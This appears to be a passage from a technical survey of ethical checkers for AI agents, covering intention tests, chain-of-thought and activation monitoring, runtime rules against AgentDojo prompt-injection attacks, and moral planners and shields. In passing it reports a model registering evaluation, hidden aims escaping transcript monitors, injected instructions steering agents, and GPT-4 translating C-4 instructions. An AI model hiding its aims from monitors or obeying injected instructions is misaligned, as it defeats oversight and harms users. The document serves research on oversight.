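Engineers usually know what reward they trained an agent on, but they cannot be sure of its intention from the reward alone, because the agent may have learned to pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin, which by default is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers found that an agent trained this way had learned to run to the end of the level, and it ignored the coin when they moved it elsewhere.

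*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate a test that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. The default agent still ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

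Ward and colleagues also applied the test to GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that the model had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

Another example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. It seems much more likely that the extra sentence made the danger obvious. With a language model, the tester usually guarantees an outcome by adding words to the prompt, and those words can change the answer for other reasons.

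Still, "impossible" was probably too strong a word for black boxes. A tester could apply the test by putting both cars in a simulator with an empty lane beside the dog, and only the ordinary car would take the lane. But this would show the system's general tendency, while the gray-box requirement concerns its intention at the moment of a particular action. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities only if the agent chooses optimally under every such change, and no real system does.

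*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) considers an autonomous car that has hit a pedestrian, and looks for evidence of intent in the car's policy, a model of the environment and the trace of the accident. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the two quantities that such an analysis uses. The intention quotient measures how close the policy comes to the best policy for bringing about the outcome. Agency is the gap between the best and the worst policy for that outcome. If agency is low, the car could hardly have influenced what happened, so its behaviour is poor evidence for or against intent.

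In the dog case, both cars would have the highest possible intention quotient for killing the dog, because both choose the action that kills it. Agency is also high, since each car could have spared the dog. An investigator would have to look at other situations, ideally ones where neither the human nor the dog needed to die.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A checker can read it before allowing a tool call, so it seems an obvious place to look for the model's intentions.

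*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of whether a model's chain of thought is useful to a human reader. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. Both differ from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning that produced the output. A model can write a clear and complete argument for an action it chose for some other reason.

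How much the text reveals about a hidden consideration seems to depend on what that consideration affects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. This suggests that a harmful aim that requires a long plan is more likely to appear in the text than a preference that affects only the final choice. The cruel car is an even harder case because its liking for dead dogs doesn't change what it does in the dilemma, so a complete and correct argument for hitting the dog need not include it.

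### Reading the activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. Researchers have two main ways to get readable information out of these activations.

A probe is a simple function that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected deceptive intent, and notes that probes often flag problems earlier and with less computation than programs that classify text. But a successful probe only shows that the information is present. To conclude that a representation plays a causal role, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains. A representation of "the dog will die" would presumably exist in both cars, so the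 checker has to determine whether it is a reason for the action.

Researchers also have to guess the form in which a network stores what they are looking for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that had learned to plan its moves in a game, and found the plan in concepts attached to individual squares of the board. Probes trained to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than a baseline. A checker designed to look for a list of future actions would have missed the plan almost entirely.

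The natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of this guessing by turning activations into ordinary sentences. One model writes a text about an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples beforehand. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the method showed that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, Claude registered that it was being evaluated.

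In principle, these readings could help in the case where reading the transcript fails. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript monitor only if the activations contain something the text does not, such as a secret the model acquired in training. The cruel car's liking for dead dogs would be such a secret.

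However, there are several reasons not to treat the readings as a record of intentions. The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may rely on what such a model would typically represent. It may also be rewriting the text near the activation, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection. To get around this, the paper uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, so that the word is not there to copy. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that there is no ground truth about the underlying computation to compare a reading with. A reading that mentions a dead dog would be a good reason to investigate the car, but it would not establish that the car intended the dog to die.

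### Asking the system

The simplest source of evidence is the system's own answer, but people's answers about themselves give reason for caution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which participants chose between faces, the experimenters switched the faces, and the participants then had to explain their choice. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen.

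*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for a real introspective report by a language model. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, which rules out a model calling itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state before or while reporting it, which rules out a model completing "I am thinking about" with "love" only because of an internal bias towards that word. The paper adds that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate.

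Under controlled conditions, models can detect quite well when researchers have altered their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a model fine-tuned for this task reported the change in all 100 trials that contained one and reported none in 100 sham trials. Less specialised reports look worse. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models gave numerical ratings of their own internal states. The ratings moved when researchers altered the relevant state, but they were often more closely associated with a different state than with the one the models were asked about.

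Even the perfect score should give the builder of an ethical layer only limited reassurance. The researchers knew the right answer because they had made the change themselves, and they had trained the model to report it. When an intention arises in ordinary training, nobody has a known answer to check the model's report against, and a system with a harmful aim may have learned to hide it.

This evidence is therefore more useful for stopping an action than for clearing one. If a probe, a reading or the model's own reasoning suggests a harmful aim, the layer can block the action or call a person. If none of them does, that is only weak evidence that the aim is harmless. F3b nevertheless clears an action when the prover finds no bad intention. A cautious builder could instead require a proof of ¬I for every bad effect, which the gray-box requirement allows for. But no current method can supply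 that proof for a neural network, so the stricter layer would block every action with a bad effect.

### Rules that need only a trace

Many norms don't depend on intentions. For example, a bank can forbid transfers to unknown recipients regardless of an agent's reasons for making them. Whether the layer can check such a norm depends on what the trace contains.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on runs that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action. The types are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. The rule for deletion is, with □ for "always" and ♦ for "at some time in the past":

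□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

A program sorted the recorded tool calls into these types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. It then went through each run in order and flagged any risky action with no earlier approval. No language model ran during the test. In one run, for example, an agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deleted the record. The program did not flag the deletion because the confirmation came first.

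Kekatos and colleagues drew their main results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. They used its recordings of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, running without any defence. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came early enough to prevent the final harmful call.

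AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never true, and the rules raised an alarm on every action of a risky type. They therefore detected these attacks by the type of action, not by what had happened earlier in the run. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They consider the false-alarm rate too high to use the rules as a gate and suggest using them to select runs for human review. The results also depend on how the program sorts tools into types. It matched the hand-assigned types for 47 of 54 tool names. With other ways of sorting, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false-alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

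A rule that does use history worked better. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls, to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. As with the two cars, both runs end in the same kind of action, but here the record contains the relevant difference.

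They therefore replaced the general rule about money with one that fires only if the recipient has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, while the false alarm rate on benign runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. There were only 25 benign runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6.

Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models, where the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, a result they report as highly significant. The new rule can only fire where the old one already did, so it could not have added any. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than its significance. The false alarm rate fell by about 11 percentage points across the pooled runs, compared with 20 points for GPT-4o.

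### What the recordings leave out

These recordings contain almost no approvals, so they are a poor test of rules about approval. Kekatos and colleagues found none in AgentDojo's 6,899 runs. In STAC, a collection of 483 attacks assembled from individually harmless steps, a search of the tool names found approvals in 6. A search of the users' messages found more, but only 3 of the 483 runs had an approval before the harmful step, where it could have made a difference. Neither collection records real times, so neither can be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test such rules.

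Better record-keeping alone would not have produced the approvals. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, which sets the task, and no user is present afterward for the agent to ask for permission.

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, makes a useful comparison. Its domain rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes any data, and its runs average about seven user messages. In 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs, or 52.5%, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Rules about approval would therefore have something to work with there. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks such rules would catch. Kekatos and colleagues would like to see a benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks.

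For future recordings, they propose twelve fields for every event:

- **What happened:** timestamp, actor, tool, action, object and recipient
- **Where it came from and who allowed it:** source, approval ID, session ID and trust domain
- **What changed:** the state before and the state after

Most of these are easy to record, since the software that runs the agent has the information when it makes the call. A field for approvals will stay empty, though, if the agent never has to ask for approval. The record of where each value came from must also be trustworthy, because errors in it can make the rules that rely on it give wrong results.

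An engineer choosing a norm needs to know who can supply the information needed to check it. Only one row in the table below requires access to the host's intentions.

| Kind of rule | Example | Information the checker needs | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the proposed call | No transfer above a fixed amount | Tool name and arguments | The program that executes the call |
| About present facts | No cancellation of an ineligible fare | The call and the current record or sensor reading | A database or sensors |
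| About earlier events | No transfer to an unknown recipient | A trace with objects, recipients, approvals and sources | The program that runs the agent, if it records them |
| About elapsed time | Consent must be less than 24 hours old | The same trace with real timestamps | The program that runs the agent, if it records them |
| About the meaning of a text | No unsafe medical advice | The text and a way to judge its meaning | A person or another model |
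| Double effect, F1 | The action is not forbidden | A list of prohibitions | The operator |
| Double effect, F2 | The good sufficiently outweighs the bad | Predicted effects and a value for each | A model of the environment and a person who sets the values |
| Double effect, F3 | The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | The host's intentions | The host, through an explicit goal or uncertain evidence from its behaviour and internals |
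| Double effect, F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Which effects bring about which others | A causal model or an explicit plan |

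## Attaching the checker to a planner

A planner is the easiest host for an ethical checker, because it cannot run at all until an engineer has written out its goal, its actions and their effects. For a STRIPS-style planner, pre(a) stands for the preconditions of an action a, and additions(a) and deletions(a) for the facts it adds and deletes. After the action, a state s becomes

s ∪ additions(a) − deletions(a)

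Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need only a few steps to fit double effect to this design. The facts in a state serve as the effects, so somebody can give each one a moral value. The goal serves as the system's intention. If the operator also ranks the available actions, for example as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, the planner meets the gray-box requirement. That leaves F4, the ban on using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The trolley simulation tested F4 by removing objects from the description of the world. For plans, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a simpler rule about order. Effect e1 is a means to effect e2 if

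e1 ∈ pre(a1), e2 ∈ additions(a2), and a1 comes before a2

A program can check this by reading through the plan, without a theorem prover, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report no test of the rule.

### Trying the rule on a three-step plan

Suppose a hospital robot has to give a patient a drug. Its goal is "patient treated", with a value of +5. The fact "ward without power" has a value of −1, because other patients depend on electrical equipment, and everything else counts as neutral. The robot can cut the power, and some locks in the building open only when the power is off. Here are three versions of its plan:

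| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Cut the power | Walk to the bed through an open door | Cut the power |
| Step 2 | Walk to the bed through a door that opens only without power | Cut the power | Open a linen cupboard that opens only without power |
| Step 3 | Give the patient the drug | Take the drug from a cabinet that opens only without power, and give it | Give the patient the drug (the robot is already at the bed) |
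| Is the power cut a means to the treatment? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict of the rule | Means | Not a means | Means |

The rule gives the correct result for plan A because "ward without power" is a precondition of step 2, and step 3 later adds "patient treated".

In plan B, only step 3 needs the power to be off, and step 3 is also the action that treats the patient. The rule would apply only if step 3 came before itself, so the checker allows the power cut. If the engineer had split step 3 into "open the cabinet" and "give the drug", the rule would have applied. The robot would behave the same way in both cases, so the verdict depends on how finely the engineer divides that behaviour into actions.

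The rule flags plan C because step 2 needs the power to be off and step 3 comes later. It doesn't check whether step 3 depends on step 2. Blocking plan C does little harm, since cutting the power in that plan is pointless, but the same mistake can block a reasonable plan. For example, a machine needed for the treatment might unavoidably trip the ward's fuse, and the robot might fetch a blanket from the linen cupboard before the treatment is finished.

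Changing "before" to "before or the same as" would fix plan B but not plan C. To get both right, the checker has to test whether the good effect depends on the harm.

### Replaying the plan without the harm

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, criticise the rule because it doesn't account for different actions contributing to different parts of a goal, or for several actions causing something together. In their counterfactual test, the checker deletes the harmful effect from one or more of the plan's actions but keeps the actions themselves. It then reruns the plan in the model, skipping any action that has become impossible, and checks whether the goal still holds at the end. If some choice of deletions makes a goal fact fail, the harm was a means to that fact.

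This gives the right answer for all three hospital plans. If step 1 of plan A no longer turns off the power, the door stays shut and the patient gets no drug. In plan B, the cabinet stays shut. In plan C, only the linen cupboard stays shut, and the patient still gets the drug.

The checker has to try different combinations of deletions because several actions can produce the same effect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that makes an object visible by both switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. The checker has to delete "room illuminated" from both actions to change the outcome, because either one alone lights the room. But deleting every occurrence of an effect doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while removing only one changes it.

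The same model can express other principles. Lindner and colleagues allow effects that depend on conditions, and events that happen by themselves at fixed times, such as a tram moving. They assign a value to every action and every fact, and a plan's value is the sum of the values of all facts that are true at the end. They then apply six principles to two trolley problems, this time with five people on the track. The agent can pull a lever in one problem and push a man off a footbridge in the other.

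| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions has a negative value | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has a higher total value than its final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | No harm in its final state would disappear if the agent skipped some of its actions | No | No | co-NP-complete |
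| Asimovian | No other plan could have avoided any harm in its final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in its final state is a means to part of the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It satisfies deontology and do no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a total value above zero | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

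The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids harm through inaction. It permits no plan in either trolley problem, because every plan leads to a death that another plan would have avoided.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, describe this approach as reducing moral permissibility to model checking, in which a program decides whether a formula is true of a model. The model is the plan with its effects and values, and the formula expresses the ethical principle. For deontology, the formula is "not Bad(a)" for every action a in the plan. Their example is a robot trying to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise, which can either beg him or lie to him. The formula is false for any plan that includes the lie. The program can then give "lying is bad" as the reason for rejecting the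 plan, which is more useful to a moderator than a refusal with no reason.

### Where the counterfactual test goes wrong

Plan C passes the double-effect principle because cutting the power isn't a means to the treatment, the goal is good, and the final total is 5 − 1 = 4. The robot may therefore leave a ward without power for the sake of a linen cupboard it doesn't need. The plan would fail the do-no-harm principle, because the power would stay on if the robot skipped step 1. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out a condition that might have caught such a case, namely that the agent would rather not have to act at all.

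Every principle in the table except deontology checks for harm only in the final state. If the robot in plan A restores the power after treating the patient, the plan passes both "do no harm" and "do no instrumental harm" because the final state contains no harm. The cruder rule about order still catches it. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact to the model that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true forever. This works, but the engineer has to remember to add such a fact for every harm that matters even when it is temporary.

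The test for means also depends on how the engineer describes the harm. In Lindner and colleagues' model of the footbridge, the push directly makes the man "dead on the track". If that effect is deleted, he stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five, so his death counts as a means. An engineer could just as well write that the push puts him on the track and the tram then kills him. In that model, his body stops the tram whether or not he dies, so the five survive even if his death is deleted. The push would therefore satisfy the "do no instrumental harm" principle. It would still fail double effect, but only because Lindner and colleagues gave the act of pushing a value of −1 beforehand.

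### The cost of an exact answer

The last column of the table shows how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size (Stenseke 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). Deontology is tractable by this definition because the checker only has to look at each action once.

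Checking a plan against the "do no harm" principle is co-NP-complete. One set of skipped actions that removes a harm proves a plan impermissible, and a computer can verify it quickly. Proving a plan permissible requires ruling out every such set, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A plan of n actions has 2ⁿ subsets. Stenseke illustrates this kind of growth with a salad bar of 50 ingredients, which has as many combinations as a 50-action plan has subsets. Judging them all at a billion per second would take 13 days.

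To check a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle, the checker has to know what other plans could have achieved. Both checks are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as planning itself. An operator who wants to attach a small checker to a large planner should therefore avoid both principles or accept an approximate answer.

Checking double effect takes as much computation as checking do no harm in the worst case, but it will often take much less in practice. The test for means varies only the actions that produce the harm in question. If a single action cuts the power, the checker needs one replay, however long the plan is. The number of replays grows very large only when many actions produce the same harm.

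### Robots that simulate before they act

A planner's list of effects covers only what the engineer foresaw, which is a problem for a robot moving among people. The consequence engine that Alan Winfield's group built predicts effects by simulation instead. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give these scores for a robot and a human who are both heading towards a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
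|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the robot's actions are equally safe for the human, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, which in this case is to move ahead and to the right, risking a collision.

A strict double-effect checker would block this rescue because the collision is a bad effect and also the means of keeping the human out of the hole. The engine has no such rule because it evaluates only outcomes. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield acknowledges that simulation suits an ethics of consequences and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty.

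The experiments used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One of them, A, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead. The team ran three trials:

- **A alone:** A reached its goal without entering the hole in every run.
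- **A and H:** A left its route, headed H off, and then went on to its goal. It saved H in every run.
- **A, H and H2:** Two stand-ins set off towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times.

A had enough time to save at least one of them. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports that the videos show A starting towards one, detecting the other, and changing course until it was too late for both. The engine kept no memory of its previous choice, so every half second it chose again between two nearly equal emergencies. In the runs with a rescue, small differences in timing and position usually determined the outcome. The lack of memory also helped, because fresh simulations corrected earlier prediction errors as A approached H.

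Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide it, not engineers. That is a good reason not to rank one person above another, but a weaker reason not to make the robot finish a rescue it has begun. The 14 failures also show a limitation of checking actions one at a time. Each turn could look like the best move at that moment, yet the sequence saved nobody. A checker that compared complete plans would have rated going to either one above going back and forth.

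These results show that a simple robot can predict and compare outcomes fast enough to act on them. But they provide little evidence about rescuing people, since H's own obstacle avoidance made it turn away, and Winfield (2025) points out that the "collision" scored as 4 was not actually a collision. The robot also relied on an external tracking system for positions, a laptop to run the simulation, and a map the team had programmed in advance.

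When Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a separate component, partly to prove things about it, they also changed how it combines the scores. The original implementation added up weighted scores for reaching the goal, for danger and for closeness to a human in danger. The new version filters the actions in order of priority. It keeps those with the lowest total danger to humans, and of these, the ones with the lowest danger to the robot. The robot's ordinary selection then chooses the remaining action that brings it nearest to its goal. The filter's structure guarantees that progress towards the goal can never outweigh a danger to a person, whereas with a weighted sum the engineer has to choose weights that ensure this.

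The filter still could not save everyone. In a simulated five-by-five grid, the robot always moved first to a far corner, and the filter allowed it because neither human was in detectable danger yet. When both humans then moved towards the hole, the hole lay between the robot and one of them, which made the rescue impossible.

### Checking one plan, ranking several, or steering the search

The checker can use a principle to accept or reject a finished plan or to rank several finished plans. An engineer can also use the same principle to influence the planner while it searches.

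*Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, compared checking finished plans against the do-no-harm principle with using the principle to steer the search. The test problems were versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. The ordinary planner found the shortest solution to each of the four puzzles, but the train crashed in one and the cat died in the other three.

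In one version, the planner searched as usual, and a checker tested each plan that reached the goal. If the plan failed, the search continued. Another version also computed the avoidable harm of unfinished plans and penalized harmful ones, so that the planner would try others first. A third used a penalty that was quicker to compute, because it counted all harms, avoidable or not, and left the exact check until a plan reached the goal. The times below are from runs in which the planner had no estimate of its distance from the goal.

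| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ordinary plan | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the permissible plan | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Checking finished plans only | 0.002 s | 0.035 s | 0.216 s | 851 s |
| Exact penalty during the search | 0.009 s | 3.5 s | 0.321 s | Over 1 hour |
| Cheap penalty, exact check at the end | 0.008 s | 0.037 s | 0.168 s | 744 s |

Checking finished plans worked surprisingly well, although in puzzle 4 the checker had to go through 4,674 candidates. It rejected most of them immediately, because it first tested what would have happened if the player had done nothing, and in that case the cat would have lived. The accepted plan took the most computation. Puzzle 4 includes a train crash that nobody can prevent, so the checker had to try all 4,194,304 subsets of the 22-step plan to establish that the player wasn't responsible. Puzzle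 3 is the same puzzle without the crash, and its accepted plan contained no harm, so the checker didn't need to run this search.

Benninger also found that a checker can miss avoidable harm because of how the engineer wrote the actions. In the version he tested, each move specified its start and end squares, as in "move right from this square to that one". If the checker skips an early move, the player is on a different square, so the later moves become impossible and the checker skips them too. It then doesn't test the alternative in which the player would have pushed the crate off the track, and it may approve a plan that causes an avoidable crash. Writing the actions without fixed squares solved this, but the time the planner needed to translate one small puzzle rose from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds. Benninger therefore ran the comparison with the fixed-square version, despite its flaw.

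Checking a finished plan is the natural choice when the engineer can't or doesn't want to change the planner. But a planner that returns one plan and stops will not produce the 22-step alternative by itself. Krarup and colleagues describe a program that wraps around an existing planner, adds a constraint such as "beg Frank" to the planning problem, and has the planner solve it again. The program then evaluates both plans under the chosen principle and explains the difference. A human suggests the constraint, and the researchers had not yet tested with users whether the explanations help.

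Ranking is more useful when every available plan does some harm, because a strict checker would then reject them all. Lindner and colleagues mention a 2016 method, also by Dennis and others, that orders plans by their worst violations. The six principles in the table give only a yes or a no, so somebody has to decide how serious each violation is before the plans can be ranked. The result also depends on which plans the planner offers, so if all of them kill the cat, the selected plan will too.

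Steering the search can avoid this, but the engineer needs access to the planner's code. The exact penalty was slowest in puzzle 4, because the checker also had to examine unfinished plans. Nearly all of them included the train crash that nobody can prevent, and to confirm that such a plan contained no avoidable harm, the checker had to try every subset of its actions. The planner also cannot discard an unfinished plan for containing an avoidable harm, since a later action might undo it. Under deontology, by contrast, the engineer can delete the forbidden actions from the planner's list, and every plan it finds will comply. For the do-no-harm principle, combining the quickly computed penalty with an exact check at the end produced a permissible plan fastest on the two hardest puzzles. Four small puzzles are limited evidence, but the combination has the further advantage that a mistake in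 the penalty can only waste time, because every plan must still pass the final check before it goes ahead.

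## Attaching the checker to learned and hybrid systems

A learned agent gives a checker much less information than a planner does. A typical Pac-Man agent has learned a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. On each turn it takes the action with the highest estimate. It outputs only the action, such as "North" or "Stop". It doesn't state a goal or list the action's effects, and nobody has marked those effects as good or bad. An engineer can either rebuild the agent to provide this information or put a translator between the agent and the checker.

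### Adding goals and effects to a decision process

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched the first option for POMDPs, the models of decisions under uncertainty. They suggest splitting each state into variables s₁ to sₙ. Every value that a variable can take gets a utility μ, and the reward for a state is the sum of these utilities:

reward(s) = Σ μ(sᵢ ⇝ v)

Here sᵢ ⇝ v means variable sᵢ has the value v. For a kitchen robot, one variable might record whether the soup is hot and another whether the floor is wet. If the robot heats the soup and spills some, the checker registers a good effect and a bad one instead of a single new state. The designer also names one or more goal states, which the system tries to reach while collecting reward. The checker can then treat the goal as the system's intention, as it does with a planner.

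A sum of separate values can't express a harm that depends on a combination. For example, a hot stove and a child in the kitchen are each harmless on their own, but a child next to a hot stove is in danger. The engineer can add a variable for "child next to hot stove", but has to think of that combination first.

The formula also uses the same numbers, μ, for the agent's reward and the moral value of its effects. If μ is Pac-Man's game reward, which gives 200 points for eating a frightened ghost, eating ghosts counts as a good effect. If μ contains moral values instead, the agent has a new reward and needs new training. The engineer could use separate functions for the agent and the checker, but the goal states raise the same problem. Adding a goal to the model doesn't change a policy that was trained without it, so the checker would use the designer's intended goal rather than the one the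 agent pursues.

So the sketch describes a rebuilt, or at least retrained, host, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call a "modified" POMDP model. They did not test the sketch, and it doesn't define when one effect is a means to another, although F4 requires such a definition. They also acknowledge that their logic cannot handle uncertainty, which is the reason for using a POMDP, and that they have said little about how the logic could work with a learning agent.

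### Shields, before or after the choice

Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues developed for safety rules, does not change the agent's goals or reward. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "until". Before the agent starts, a program combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment and works out which actions could lead to an unsafe state. At runtime, the shield only has to look up the result for the current situation. Because the program also considers later moves, the shield can block an action that would make an unsafe state unavoidable several moves later.

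The engineer can place the check before or after the agent's choice. If the check comes first, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent picks the one it ranks highest. This suits an agent with a Q function, which can rank any list of actions. If the check comes afterwards, the agent proposes one action and the shield either allows it or replaces it. This also works with an agent that outputs only its final choice, and the shield has only one action to examine. However, the replacement may be a poor move by the agent's own criteria, because the shield has no information about how the agent would rank the other actions.

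For an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action, the two placements differ only when that action is forbidden, because if it is allowed, it still ranks highest on the shortened list.

Ethical and legal norms are often hard to write in temporal logic. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A machine needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as unsafe, such as coming within a metre of another object. Somebody could write all this into temporal formulas by hand, but could easily make a mistake. Duties that arise only after a violation, such as the duty to paint a forbidden fence white, are a more basic problem. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning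 policies*, argue that linear temporal logic cannot express them. They also want to change the norms while the agent is running, which a shield computed in advance doesn't allow.

### The normative supervisor, step by step

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a "normative supervisor" that sits inside a trained agent's control loop and evaluates the norms again at every move. One part of the agent works out the current state and the possible moves. The supervisor removes the moves that break a norm, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q value.

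In the game Pac-Man, the supervisor first receives Pac-Man's position, the positions of the two ghosts, whether they are frightened, and the possible moves. A simple labelling function turns these into facts such as pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) and scared(ghost). The supervisor doesn't need a model of how the game develops, so it requires less preparation than a shield.

The ban on eating ghosts is a single rule in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose rules can have exceptions:

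⇒ₒ ¬eat(pacman, ghost)

The arrow marks a rule that holds by default, and the small "o" marks an obligation. But Pac-Man has no action called "eat". He can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. Neufeld and colleagues fill this gap with constitutive norms, which specify what counts as what. Going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is frightened and "in range" to the north, meaning that it is at most one square away from the square Pac-Man would enter. In their logic, this becomes:

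scared(ghost), inNorthRange(pacman, ghost), O(¬eat(pacman, ghost)) ⇒ₒ ¬North

If Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a frightened ghost is at (2,5), going north would take him to (2,4), one square from the ghost. The rule forbids this move because the ghost might move to the same square. The other four actions remain available because they keep him at least two squares from the ghost. The ghosts move at random, so this one may well go somewhere else. The rule the machine checks is therefore stricter than "do not eat ghosts", because it forbids any move that could result in eating one.

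A theorem prover called SPINdle then works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden. To prove an obligation, it must find a supporting rule whose conditions are met and show that every rule for the opposite either has unmet conditions or loses to a stronger rule. Permissions are encoded as "defeaters", which can block a prohibition but can't create a duty. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, which matters because the calculation runs at every move.

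Finally, the supervisor removes every action that the prover has shown to be forbidden. If the prover finds that an action is obligatory, the result must include it. Every other action counts as permitted, so an action passes if a fact needed to prove it forbidden is missing, as with condition F1 of double effect.

### Choosing the least bad action

Sometimes no action complies. Pac-Man may be in a corridor with a frightened ghost on each side, for example. The supervisor then tests each action by adding the assumption that Pac-Man is obliged to take it. It runs the prover again, ignores the conclusions, and reads in the prover's log how many rules applied and how many were defeated:

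score = rules applied − rules defeated

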